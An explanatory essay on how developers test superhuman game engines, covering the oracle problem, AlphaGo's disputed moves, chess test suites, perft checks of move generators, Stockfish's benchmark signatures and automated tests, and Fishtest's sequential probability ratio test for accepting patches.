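# How developers of superhuman game engines tested software they could not out-judge

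## Why a program that outplays its makers is hard to test

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a game. The best engines for checkers, chess, Go and several forms of poker are superhuman, meaning they are stronger than the best human players in ordinary match play. They can still have ordinary software faults, such as a wrongly coded rule or a search that skips a move it should have examined. Engines that use neural networks can also misjudge whole families of positions that seldom came up in training. Developers had to find these faults even though they could not say which move was right in most positions. Developers of general AI models, such as large language models, have a similar difficulty when a model does work they cannot judge, and they often lack the rules and scores that a game provides.

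### The oracle problem

Ordinary software testing depends on somebody knowing the correct output. A tester runs a payroll program on an invented employee, works out the wage by hand and compares the two figures. Software engineers call whatever supplies the correct answer an oracle. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) pointed out that there is often no oracle. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if finding the correct output is possible in principle but too hard in practice. Her examples included programs that people write to learn an answer they don't already know. She suggested that testers could still write a second program independently and compare the outputs, or run the program on simple inputs whose answers they knew. This difficulty is now called the oracle problem.

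Game engines are an extreme case of software that is hard to test. In *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) ask how a tester could call an engine's move or evaluation wrong when the engine plays better than any tester. A grandmaster could not settle the matter either. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) observe that strong chess players themselves go to the engines for reliable evaluations.

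A move from a March 2016 match shows why such a program is hard to test. DeepMind had arranged five games in Seoul between its Go program, AlphaGo, and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. Early in the fifth game, AlphaGo made a move that looked bad to the experts. In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), wrote that it "looked like a mistake" but might have been a creative and effective new idea. He left the question open even though he had professional commentators at hand. AlphaGo won after 280 moves, but the win does not settle whether the move was good, since a player can win despite a bad move.

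Two other moves from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol show that a tester could not safely rely on either expert judgment or the program's record. Professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game for a mistake, so a tester who relied on their judgment would have reported it as a fault. Yet Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that a hundred or so moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. In the fourth game, AlphaGo answered a brilliant move by Lee with a plain mistake at move 79 and lost. A tester who trusted the program because it had won the first three games would have let that mistake pass.

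Experts could misread AlphaGo's moves because it maximized its probability of winning and ignored the margin. It would prefer a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half to an 80 percent chance of winning by twenty, a choice that can look slack to a professional. The Go commentary in DeepMind's *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* suggests that players also reject some moves merely because they clash with their training, or for fear of ridicule.

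Stronger engines have since evaluated move 37. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later Go program, would have made one other exchange of stones first and then played the same move. A contributor to the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, who disclaims expert strength, reports that newer engines rate the move as very good but not optimal, and that it barely changed AlphaGo's chances. That fits poorly with Hassabis's description of the move as decisive, though both accounts agree that it was no blunder. A stronger program can therefore sometimes serve as the missing oracle several years later, but the strongest program of the day has no stronger program to check it.

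### How an engine chooses a move

A game engine uses search to look ahead and evaluation to score the positions it reaches. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes both for Stockfish 8, a version of the leading open-source chess engine. Its evaluation was a weighted sum of features designed by people, including material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Chess engines report such scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The search works back from the ends of the lines it has examined to the current position, choosing the best move for the side to play at each step. Alpha-beta pruning abandons a line once the search has proved that a player has a better option elsewhere.

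That cut is safe, but Stockfish makes many others based on rules of thumb. One rule is that making a move is better than passing, which is false in the rare positions where every legal move does harm. Programmers accept occasional oversights because the time saved lets the engine look further ahead elsewhere. This makes it hard for a tester to define a fault, because an engine that misses the best move may be working exactly as its programmer intended.

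DeepMind's AlphaZero, the subject of the same paper, works differently, and the open-source programs KataGo (for Go) and Leela Chess Zero (for chess) follow its design. For each position, a neural network produces a policy, which gives each legal move a probability before any search, and a value, which estimates the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. People often speak of a policy network and a value network because, according to Google DeepMind, the original AlphaGo used two separate networks. The search then runs many short simulations from the current position. Each one follows moves that have a high probability, a good average value and few visits so far, until it reaches a new position. The network scores that position, and the score goes into the averages of all the moves that led there. In a match the program plays the move with the most visits, and developers measure the amount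 of search by the number of visits. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that the policy limits the breadth of the search and the value limits its depth. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

Evaluation errors also affect the two designs differently. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging over many positions tends to cancel the network's errors, whereas an alpha-beta search can carry the largest error through to the move it recommends. Stockfish has since replaced its handmade sum with a small neural network but kept the alpha-beta search.

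AlphaZero's network began with random settings and learned from self-play, that is, from games of the program against itself. Each game ended in a result z, which the rules alone determined. Training then adjusted the settings θ of the network to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the value the network gave to a position, p is its policy there, and π is the distribution over moves that the search produced. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second pulls p towards π, and the last keeps the network's settings from growing too large. The method works because search improves on the raw network. As *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains, the new games are slightly better than the ones the network has already learned from, so it always has a slightly better player to imitate. The developers supplied almost no human knowledge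 of the game apart from the rules, so they had no description of good play against which to compare the finished program.

In self-play, a program that trains only against its current version can fit its play too closely to that one opponent, so *Reinforcement Learning* recommends keeping older versions as opponents too. Even so, researchers later trained opponents that beat top Go programs by steering them into positions they handled badly.

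Poker adds hidden cards and chance. A chess engine can search from the position on the board, but a poker program does not have access to the opponent's cards. The value of a bet also depends on what the same player would have done with other hands, because the opponent uses the bet to infer what the player holds. If a player bets only with strong cards, opponents soon stop calling. A good strategy therefore mixes actions, such as bluffing with some hands some of the time, and often no single action is correct. Luck also makes the quality of play hard to judge from results, since a sound call can lose a large pot and a foolish one can win it.

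### What "superhuman" means

Players and programmers compare strength on the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating exceeds an opponent's by D points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. In 2017 AlphaZero played a match of 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72, for a score of 64 percent. Setting D to 100 gives 1 / (1 + 0.562), or 0.64, so AlphaZero performed like a player rated 100 points above Stockfish under those conditions. The scale measures differences only, and a difference describes an average over whole games. A program can rank far above every human and still have particular positions that it plays like a beginner.

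By this measure, programs passed people at different times in different games. In checkers, Chinook took the world title in 1994 after the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the six-game rematch in 1997 by only 3½ to 2½. It took roughly another decade of matches to put the engines' lead beyond doubt. In Go, AlphaGo beat Lee by 4 to 1 in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie by 3 to 0 in 2017. People took time to accept the program's superiority, and a Go player interviewed by Lantz in *go lives* remembers that they still gave Ke Jie a chance, wrongly in his view. In poker, Libratus beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus did so at the six-player game in 2019.

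### Test positions, and how programs outgrew them

Before programs surpassed strong players, chess programmers had something close to an oracle. They showed their programs' games to strong players and asked what was wrong with the play. They also ran their programs on positions whose best move was known from books. Lang and Smith (1993), in *A Test Suite for Chess Programs*, assembled 5,551 such positions from about 25 sources, mostly by scanning the diagrams. They thought a good test position had a single best move and came with an explanation, so that a programmer could find out why the program had failed or why the position was a bad test. Gnuchess, a free program of the time, solved between 16 and 71 percent of the positions in each file.

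Some programmers turned test scores into ratings. *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated* did this with a well-known set of 24 positions. A program that scored 15 got a rating of about 2300 and one that scored 11 got about 2100, a difference of about 50 rating points per position.

Test positions were less reliable for judging the strongest programs. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, solved 297 of 299 positions from a popular book of tactics when it was still weaker than the human world champion. By then, years of use had revealed one wrong answer in the book and 24 positions with a second solution as good as the printed one. Lang and Smith guessed that 2 to 3 percent of their own questions were faulty. They thought this harmless as long as no program could score 80 percent, because nearly all the misses would then be the program's mistakes. But when a program misses only one position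 in a hundred, the miss may well be an error in the test. Another author's test, which converted scores into ratings, was typically off by about 80 points across 46 computers, but it rated Deep Thought 379 points too low.

Using more expert moves did not help. Several researchers had used whole grandmaster games as tests and counted only the grandmaster's move as correct, so a program lost a mark even when it found a better one. Lang and Smith objected that such a test presumably cannot measure a player stronger than the grandmasters, and that many positions have more than one good move.

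Even below that level, an engine can get better at solving test positions without getting better at winning games. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Testing* warns programmers against tuning an engine on test positions for this reason. In one case, a change made an engine discard moves almost at random, which let it look further ahead. It solved more positions, because it found more solutions by luck than it lost through blunders, but its programmer estimated that its playing strength fell by 500 Elo or more. The usual scoring also hides the size of a mistake, because a harmless second-best move and a move that gives away a rook both count as failures.

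Programmers kept making test sets but had engines do part of the expert's job. jomega, in *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, describes a collection of 1,500 positions that Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan began around 2008. A forum post by michiguel, in *Bishop Verses Knight EPD test suite*, quotes Corbit as announcing that powerful engines had already analyzed the new positions. That probably removed many errors, but it also means that a high score partly measures agreement with older engines. A sudden drop in the number of solved positions is still a quick sign that the latest change has broken something.

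### What a game still offers a tester

Games have exact rules, and in chess these determine which moves are legal and when the game is over. Testers can therefore check whether an engine applies the rules correctly, even if they can't judge its choice of moves. The rules also let them construct tests with known answers, because programmers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. Other tests compare two answers that must agree. For example, a position and its mirror image with the colours exchanged must have the same value for the player to move, even if the tester doesn't know that value.

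The result of a game is also beyond dispute, even when people disagree about individual moves, such as AlphaGo's move 37. But a single result depends on every move in the game, good and bad, and in poker on the cards dealt as well, so it doesn't show whether a particular move was good.

Playing many games partly makes up for developers' inability to judge a program's moves. Lee Sedol's five games against AlphaGo took a week. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours of chess training, more than a thousand a second, although it used thousands of specialised chips. An ordinary developer with far less hardware can still run thousands of fast games overnight and use a statistical rule called the sequential probability ratio test to decide when to stop. An improvement of 2 Elo points raises the expected score against the old version from 50 to about 50.3 percent. An expert watching the games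 would not notice the difference, but it shows up in the results of tens of thousands of games.

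## Checking the rules code and the reproducibility of a search

An engine's move generator is the code that lists the legal moves in a position. The search considers only the moves on that list, so it can miss a defence if a legal move is left out, or choose a line that depends on an impossible defence if an illegal move is included. Developers can check this code exactly, because the rules determine the list. They can also check exactly whether a program still behaves as it did before a change, by comparing its output with its earlier output.

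### Counting every legal line of play

Chess programmers test the move generator with perft, short for "performance test". The program plays every legal move from a given position, then every legal reply to each of those moves, and so on to a chosen depth. It counts the lines of play that reach that depth. If perft(P, d) stands for the count from position P at depth d, then

perft(P, 0) = 1

perft(P, d) = the sum of perft(P after m, d − 1) over all legal moves m in P

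Programmers measure depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. From the starting position White has 20 moves, 16 with pawns and 4 with knights. Black has 20 replies to each, which makes 400 lines. After that the number of choices depends on the moves already played, so simple multiplication no longer works. *Number of possible chess games at the end of the n-th ply*, in the online encyclopedia of number sequences OEIS, lists totals of 8,902, 197,281 and 4,865,609 for three, four and five plies.

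Programmers can compare totals only if they count in the same way. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Perft* excludes games that end in mate before the last ply. Eight games end in mate on the fourth ply, so a program that included them would get 4,865,617 at five plies, a total that OEIS lists separately. Perft also ignores draws by repetition, by the fifty-move rule and by lack of mating material, so an engine can pass it and still mishandle them.

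Nobody can count millions of lines by hand, so the agreed totals come from separately written programs that reached the same number. This is Weyuker's idea of using a second program as the oracle. Robert Hyatt, in a post quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki, recalls doing this in the 1980s with his program Cray Blitz. After his team rewrote its move generator in assembly language, they compared its counts with those of the old FORTRAN version until the two matched. When Peter Österlund announced a total for 14 plies in 2013, about 6 × 10¹⁹ lines, the programmer Steven Edwards objected in *Perft(14) revisited* that a calculation of that size needed independent validation, and he started one. Ankan Banerjee confirmed the figure in 2016. Such agreement is strong evidence, but the programs are compared with one another and not with a formal definition of the rules, so they would agree on a wrong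 total if their programmers misread a rule in the same way.

Matching the correct counts for the first few plies is weak evidence that rules code is correct. OEIS also lists counts for chess without any rule about check, where a player may even capture the king, and these match the real counts for three plies. Boye's sequence, *Number of chess games with n plies (another version)*, matches for four plies but is 32 too low at the fifth. According to a note in the entry, the exact rules behind it are uncertain.

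| Plies | Agreed total | No rule about check | Boye's sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 8,902 | 8,902 | 8,902 |
| 4 | 197,281 | 197,742 | 197,281 |
| 5 | 4,865,609 | 4,897,256 | 4,865,577 |

Some developers test the move generator by replaying recorded games through it. If it rejects a move that somebody legally played, its list is missing that move. This test cannot detect illegal moves that the generator also allows. Skarda (2025), in *Chess Devlog*, considers detecting them the main advantage of perft, since extra moves raise perft's total.

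### From a wrong total to one faulty move

A wrong total shows that the rules code has a fault, but not where it is. Many engines therefore have a "divide" command that splits the total by first move. At five plies, for example, 405,385 lines begin with 1.e4 and 181,046 with 1.a3. The programmer compares these numbers with a trusted engine's, plays a move whose count is wrong, reduces the depth by one and repeats the comparison.

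In *Best way to debug perft?*, Rosenfeld used this method to trace a fault that added one line to the correct total of 119,060,324 at six plies. He found a discrepancy after 1.g3 and continued from that position until he reached 1.g3 d5 2.Bh3 Qd6 3.Bxc8 Kxc8. The last move is illegal because the black king jumps two squares to capture the bishop. Rosenfeld's code treated a two-square king move as possible castling. It should then have checked that the landing square was empty, but a branching mistake skipped this check when an enemy piece stood there.

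Castling causes many such faults because it depends on earlier moves. A program must remember whether the king and rook have moved, and it must cancel the right to castle with a rook if the opponent captures that rook in its corner. *Finding bugs in legal move generation or make/unmake move functions (Python)* warns that an engine without this step will castle with no rook. In *thirteenth devlog*, a programmer finds that his code listed 39 moves in a position that has 38 because it allowed castling with a rook that had just come from a promoted pawn.

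En passant lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares, as if it had advanced only one. The capture removes two pawns from the same row, which can expose the king. One standard test position, which programmers discuss in *Impossible perft question*, has White's king on a5, a white pawn on b5 and a black rook on h5. If Black plays c7–c5, White may not capture en passant, because that would open the row between the rook and the king. A program that checks only whether the capturing pawn shields the king will wrongly allow the capture.

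Faults in pawn promotion are usually simpler. A pawn that reaches the last row can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, so the program must list four moves. If the pawn can get there by advancing or by capturing on either side, the program must list twelve. The code in the *thirteenth devlog* at first counted each promotion as one move instead of four.

### Faults that a correct total can hide

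Two errors can cancel in a total. If a program lists promotion to a queen twice and omits promotion to a knight, it still lists four moves for the pawn, so its count one ply deep is correct. Deeper counts will usually be wrong, because a queen has more moves than a knight, but this isn't guaranteed. In *Perft stats discrepencies*, Vining reports correct totals in some positions where his program's more detailed statistics were wrong. Cancelling errors could explain this, but so could a mistake in the code that gathers the statistics.

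Tracing can also fail. In *A method guaranteed to localize the toughest perft() bugs*, Edwards, who posts as sje, points out that a faulty program may give a wrong total at one depth and correct totals at lower ones. For example, an engine described in *Get MoveGen errorfree* read en passant rights correctly when a tester typed in a position, but did not pass them correctly from move to move. If a tester had followed the usual method and set up the suspect position, the fault would have disappeared. Edwards's remedy is to have a trusted program and the faulty one each write every line of play to a file. Sorting and comparing the files exposes each missing or extra line, even where the totals agree.

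Perft can also miss a fault because no line in the test reaches it. *You gotta love Perft... just not too much!* (Bryant, 2019) describes a bug in Bryant's engine Colossus that perft runs over hundreds of billions of positions had not detected. He noticed it when Colossus announced a mate in 8 in a position where somebody had found a mate in 89. Colossus had treated a queen check as mate, although Black could block it by promoting a pawn. Its code for escaping from check omitted this defence for Black but handled it correctly for White.

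Programmers in the same discussion disagreed about how to choose test positions. Uri Blass proposed adding up two-ply counts from a million or so positions in real games, since nobody can think of every special case. Martin Sedlak preferred 20 to 30 artificial positions that test the awkward rules, because nearly all ordinary positions don't involve them. Bryant's bug supports Sedlak's view. Three years earlier, another programmer had replied to Rosenfeld with a list of tests based partly on Sedlak's positions. In one test on that list, Black can promote a pawn to block a check, and running it takes fewer than four million lines.

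A list of test positions covers only the cases somebody has already thought of. In *kiwipete perft position*, programmers tried a bizarre position with eleven rooks. An engine called Skipper, which assigned castling rights by rook number, counted 265,703 lines at four plies instead of the correct 266,260. Another contributor's program also failed on this position, although it had passed every position on the wiki's standard list.

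A search can have bugs even when its move generator is correct. For this reason, a contributor to *Get MoveGen errorfree* has rarely found perft useful. His engines' bugs included moves lost during sorting and stored moves reused in the wrong position because two positions shared an identification key, and perft does not normally run the code responsible. *Illegal king captures generated during qsearch despite legal move filtering* describes an engine with correct perft results whose search still tried to capture kings.

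### The benchmark signature

Developers also test the search by comparing it with its own past behaviour. Stockfish's bench command searches a fixed set of positions with fixed settings and reports the total number of positions, or nodes, it visited. The developers call this number the version's signature. Stockfish's *Contributor Guidelines* give 4,190,940 as an example.

A node count can identify a program's behaviour because small changes spread through the search. If a change slightly raises the evaluation of one position, the engine may cut off a line it used to examine, or examine one it used to cut off, and the total then almost always changes. A programmer who only renames variables or rearranges code expects exactly the same count, and a different one means the program now searches differently.

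Stockfish's developers require every patch description to end with either "No functional change" or "Bench:" and the new signature. The *Guidelines* give as examples a patch that fixed the length of a version label without changing the search, and one that removed a multiplier from the evaluation and had a signature of 4,017,320. A new signature does not show whether the engine plays better or worse, so the developers also ran matches to check that the second patch had not made it weaker.

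An engine's behaviour may also change while its signature stays the same. Hammer's *Proper Engine Testing* compares the benchmark to a fingerprint but describes a change with the same output only as "likely" to be non-functional. The benchmark cannot detect a change in code that its positions never reach, so Hammer recommends including unusual positions, such as those with one legal move or those where every move does harm. Stockfish's developers accept small clean-ups, such as corrected typos, based on the signature. They normally also test larger rewrites with a non-regression match, which can reveal crashes and slowdowns.

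The signature works only if the search is reproducible. A search that stops after one second visits a slightly different number of nodes on each run, because the computer's speed varies, so a benchmark has to stop at a fixed depth or node count. The program must also start with the same contents in memory, because engines save work by storing results from earlier searches, and these can change what a later search does. In 2015 Stockfish's developers added a function that clears all such memory, so that two benchmarks in a row give the same number (lucasart, 2015, *Dev Builds » 20150507-2120*). Two years later they found that a search could depend on whether the user had first sent an optional "new game" command. VandeVondele (2017) fixed this in *Dev Builds » 20170516-0154* by having Stockfish carry out the command at startup.

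Reproducibility also helps with debugging. A developer who sees a strange move can repeat the search that produced it and follow it step by step.

### Stockfish's automatic tests

Stockfish's developers have automated these checks. In January 2017, VandeVondele added four scripts to the project (*Dev Builds » 20170109-0930*). One compares the signature with the expected value, another checks perft totals in several positions, and a third checks that a search is reproducible. The fourth runs the engine under tools that look for memory errors. The copy of Stockfish 17 kept by the Linux distribution Debian still has all four in its test folder, though the memory tests are now in Python.

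The project's servers also compile Stockfish for many kinds of processor and operating system. Debian's *compilation.yml*, which controls this process in Stockfish 17, requires each compiled program to reproduce the same signature. This can catch a compiler fault or a mistake in processor-specific code, neither of which would show up on the developer's own machine.

The memory tools find faults that may leave the engine's moves unchanged for a long time. The manual for one such tool, Valgrind (2026), describes a program that reserves space for ten numbers and then writes an eleventh. The extra number may overwrite something important or nothing, so the program can seem to work. Valgrind checks each memory access and reports the line of code responsible, but it makes programs run 20 to 30 times slower. Stockfish's developers also use sanitizers, checks that the compiler builds into the program.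 Vreuls (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210605-0938*, let developers combine a sanitizer for memory addresses with one for operations whose result the programming language leaves undefined. The developers have also run Stockfish, which can search on several processor cores at once, under thread checkers. These tools report when two threads use the same memory without coordinating. Such faults are hard to find by ordinary testing because they may depend on timing.

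The automatic tests have also had faults. Next Chess Move's *Port instrumented testing to python* quotes a developer's explanation that the memory tests had been "a bit flawed" for an unknown length of time and sometimes timed out at random. The developers rewrote them. Another change, described in Next Chess Move's *Refactor the CI workflows*, reorganised the build process so that the servers would test every program Stockfish released.

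An engine that passes all these tests follows the rules in the positions tried, behaves as it did before and shows no memory fault in the code that ran, but it may still play badly. Hammer advises developers to begin with an engine that picks legal moves at random. That engine can pass perft, and it will choose the same moves on every run if it always starts from the same random seed.

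## Accepting changes by self-play matches

Developers can rarely tell by reading a change to an engine whether it will make the engine play better. They have the new version play the old one and keep the change if the new version scores well enough. Most changes to a strong engine are worth about one Elo point or less, so these matches are very long, and developers need a rule for when to stop them.

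### One patch on Fishtest

Since 2013, Stockfish's developers have run their matches on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. A patch from spring 2026, by a developer who signs as Dubslow, illustrates the procedure. Many of the values Stockfish stores from earlier searches are only upper or lower limits, because alpha-beta pruning often stops a search before it finds an exact value. The patch penalises stored limits that don't fit the range of values relevant to the current search. Nobody could tell from that description whether the patch would make the engine win more games.

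Stockfish's *Creating my first test* asks developers to submit one small idea at a time. They upload the code with its benchmark signature, and volunteers' computers play it against the current version in fast games. If the new code passes, the computers repeat the match with six times as much thinking time. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026) gives the results for Dubslow's patch. The bounds in the last row set how strict each test is.

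| | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each side | 10 s + 0.1 s a move | 60 s + 0.6 s a move |
| Games | 434,784 | 81,018 |
| Wins | 111,417 | 20,558 |
| Losses | 110,528 | 20,154 |
| Draws | 212,839 | 40,306 |
| Score | 50.10% | 50.25% |
| Measured gain | 0.7 Elo | 1.7 Elo |
| Bounds | 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 2.5 |

The developers then increased the thinking time much further and tested whether removing the patch would make Stockfish stronger. It did not in 56,636 games, and they merged the patch on 19 May 2026. Passing the tests does not guarantee a merge, because reviewers also read the code and require a larger benefit from a complicated patch.

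Volunteers' computers can be faulty or misconfigured. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, the network therefore runs a chi-squared test to flag any computer whose results differ from the others' by more than chance would explain.

The developers also occasionally play the current version against an old release. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* explains that these "regression tests" are meant to show progress, since a patch that weakens the engine is very unlikely to pass the earlier tests. In *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, a discussion started by Jouni (2025), a contributor reported two such matches against Stockfish 17, with gains of 44.76 Elo on one processor core and 40.45 on eight, each with a margin of error of 1.3. Stockfish 18 was released in January 2026, and its announcement reported a gain of up to 46 Elo over version 17, equivalent to a score of about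 57 percent, and four times as many pairs of games won as lost. Version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo more, according to Stockfish's announcement.

### How many games a small gain needs

Near equality, the slope of the Elo formula is ln 10 / 1600, or about 0.00144. An improvement of 1 Elo therefore raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.50144 points per game. Chance moves the score too. If a single result has a standard deviation of σ, the average over n games has a standard error of σ/√n. With σ = 0.3, a gain of 1 Elo equals two standard errors when

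n = (2 × 0.3 / 0.00144)² ≈ 174,000 games

A gain of half an Elo would need four times as many.

A match of fixed length wastes games when a patch is plainly bad after the first 20,000. But a developer who stops when the score looks good will accept too many useless patches, because even a useless patch is ahead by luck at some point in a long match. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, lets developers check the score after every result without raising the error rate. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, virtually all top engines now use it.

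### How the SPRT decides

The developers choose two bounds. Hypothesis H₀ is that the patch's true gain equals the lower bound, and H₁ is that it equals the upper one. After each result x, the computer asks how probable that result was under each hypothesis and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total, the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = Σ ln [ P(x | H₁) / P(x | H₀) ]

The match stops when this total reaches an upper limit A, which accepts the patch, or a lower limit B, which rejects it.

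The limits follow from the error rates the developers are willing to accept. Let α be the chance of accepting the patch when H₀ is true, and β the chance of rejecting it when H₁ is true. Any sequence of results that ends at A is e^A times as probable under H₁ as under H₀, if one ignores the small amount by which the last result overshoots the limit. Adding up all the sequences that end there gives 1 − β on one side and e^A · α on the other, so

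A = ln [(1 − β) / α]

The same argument for the lower limit gives B = ln [β / (1 − α)]. With both error rates at 5 percent, A is ln 19, or 2.94, and B is −2.94.

The bounds alone don't give the probability of every possible result, because that also depends on things like how often the two versions draw. Fishtest estimates these unknown quantities from the match itself, a variant called the generalized SPRT. In a long match its total is close to

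LLR ≈ n (s₁ − s₀) (s − (s₀ + s₁)/2) / σ²

where s is the average score so far, and s₀ and s₁ are the expected scores under the two hypotheses. The total rises while the score is above the midpoint between s₀ and s₁ and falls while it is below.

Fishtest uses normalized Elo for its bounds, which for engines of nearly equal strength is ordinary Elo divided by 2σ. The expected length of a test therefore depends only on the bounds, not on the share of draws. In Dubslow's short games σ was about 0.25, so bounds of 0 and 2 corresponded to gains of 0 and about 1 ordinary Elo. Putting s = 0.501022, s₀ = 0.5 and s₁ = 0.501454 into the formula gives 2.93, the figure Fishtest reported.

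Testing a patch takes about 160,000 games on average if its true gain equals either bound, and about 262,000 if its gain is midway between them. Tests of patches with gains well outside the bounds finish sooner. The number of games is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the bounds, so developers who want to detect gains half as large must play four times as many games.

Bounds that suit small gains are inefficient for large ones. Kaufman complained about this in *sprt and margin of error* in 2013, after his team played its engine Komodo searching eight plies deep against the same engine searching seven. The test continued until the score was 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, long after the result was obvious. Gary Linscott replied that Fishtest's settings were chosen to measure small improvements. Michel Van den Bergh, a mathematician who worked on Fishtest's statistics,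 did not think a few hundred extra games mattered, since the real savings come from recognising very small differences quickly.

The same approximation gives the chance that a patch passes. If the patch's true gain is x and the bounds are two points apart with midpoint m, the chance is 1 / (1 + 19^(m − x)). The table assumes that the gain is the same in short and long games. Its last column covers simplifications, which are patches that remove code. Both tests use more lenient bounds for these, −1.75 and 0.25.

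| True gain (normalized Elo) | Passes short test | Passes long test | Passes both | Simplification passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.0002% | 10% |
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% | 81% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% | 99% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% | over 99% |

The two tests together almost never accept a neutral patch, but they also reject most patches that gain 1 point. The developers tolerate more risk for simplifications because simpler code is valuable in itself, so one in ten code removals that lose 1 point will pass.

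### Why the games come in pairs

Two nearly equal engines would draw most of their games from the normal starting position, so Fishtest starts games from a book of openings, many of which favour one side. About three quarters of the games in the long tests of January 2020 were draws, compared with half in Dubslow's long test.

Fishtest plays each opening twice, with colours reversed, so that an opening that favours White doesn't give either version an advantage. It scores the two games as a unit, and the new version can take 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points from each pair. In Dubslow's short test, these scores occurred 1,089, 50,675, 112,949, 51,616 and 1,063 times respectively.

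Scoring by pairs also removes noise from the openings. If an opening adds b to White's expected score, the new version gains b when it plays White and loses b when it plays Black, so the pair's total is unaffected. Treating the games as separate counts b² as random variation. For Dubslow's short test, this gives a variance of 0.128 per game, compared with 0.064 when calculated from the five possible pair outcomes. Without pairs, the developers would have needed twice as many games for the same certainty. The square root of the difference between the variances is 0.25, so White could typically expect to score about 75 percent from these openings.

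### AlphaGo Zero's 55 percent rule

DeepMind used a much shorter match for AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 Go program that learned from self-play without any human games. Training saved a new version of the network every 1,000 steps. Each new version played 400 games against the best network so far, and if it won more than 55 percent, it replaced that network in generating self-play games.

AlphaGo Zero's games could not end in a draw, because White received 7.5 points for moving second and the half point rules out a tie. The standard deviation of one result is therefore 0.5, and the standard error over 400 games is 0.5/√400, or 2.5 percentage points. The 55 percent threshold for replacing the old network is two standard errors above an even score, so a network as good as the old one passes about 2 percent of the time. A network that is 10 Elo better passes about 8 percent of the time, and one that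 is 35 Elo better, enough to win 55 percent of games on average, fails half the time.

Such a rule would be useless for Stockfish, where a gain of 10 Elo from one patch would be exceptional. AlphaGo Zero's developers could use it because networks improve quickly during training, and because training continued from a rejected network and soon produced another candidate.

AlphaZero's developers dropped the rule that a new network had to win a match before replacing the old one. As Silver and colleagues describe, they kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest version for self-play. They no longer had to wait for a round of training and evaluation to finish, or play matches to choose a winner. A bad update can generate poor games for a while, but training uses games from many recent networks, which limits the damage.

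KataGo's author, David Wu, used a lenient rule in his 2019 training runs: a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one. An equally strong network passes this test slightly more than half the time, and one that would score 45 percent passes about 9 percent of the time, so the rule mainly rejects networks that are clearly worse. KataGo's later public training run has no such rule and plays separate games to rate the networks. Leela Chess Zero's developers follow AlphaZero and normally use each new network without requiring it to win a match first, though they still play matches to record its strength. Both projects still use matches to test changes to the search code, because further training will not fix a bad search.

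### Luck among thousands of tries

An error rate of 5 percent applies to a single test of a patch, and Fishtest runs thousands of tests. In the year before Stockfish 15 was released, volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games. The developers tested nearly 13,000 changes for that version and kept 200. If all 13,000 had been neutral, about 650 would have passed a short test with today's bounds, and about eight would have passed both the short and the long test.

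Developers can increase the risk of accepting a useless patch by resubmitting an idea with slightly different numbers until it passes. With 20 neutral variants, the chance that at least one passes the short test is 64 percent. The chance that at least one passes both tests is only about 1 percent, because the long test rejects most of the neutral patches that pass the short one. Fishtest's rules also restrict unions, in which a developer combines patches that narrowly failed and tests them as one. A union may contain at most two patches, and each must be trivial.

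In January 2020 a match against an old release showed that Stockfish had become weaker, although every recent patch had passed its tests. The developers removed five patches. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020) reports that each removal, tested separately in short and long games with bounds of −1.5 and 0.5, passed both tests. This doesn't prove that each patch did harm, because removing a neutral patch would usually pass too. In one long test, removing a penalty for trapped rooks produced 12,492 wins and 12,466 losses in 97,332 games, no measurable difference. Removing all five patches together produced 1,079 wins and 964 losses in 7,829 games, a gain of about 5 Elo with a margin of error of about 4. After the removal, another match against the old release came out even.

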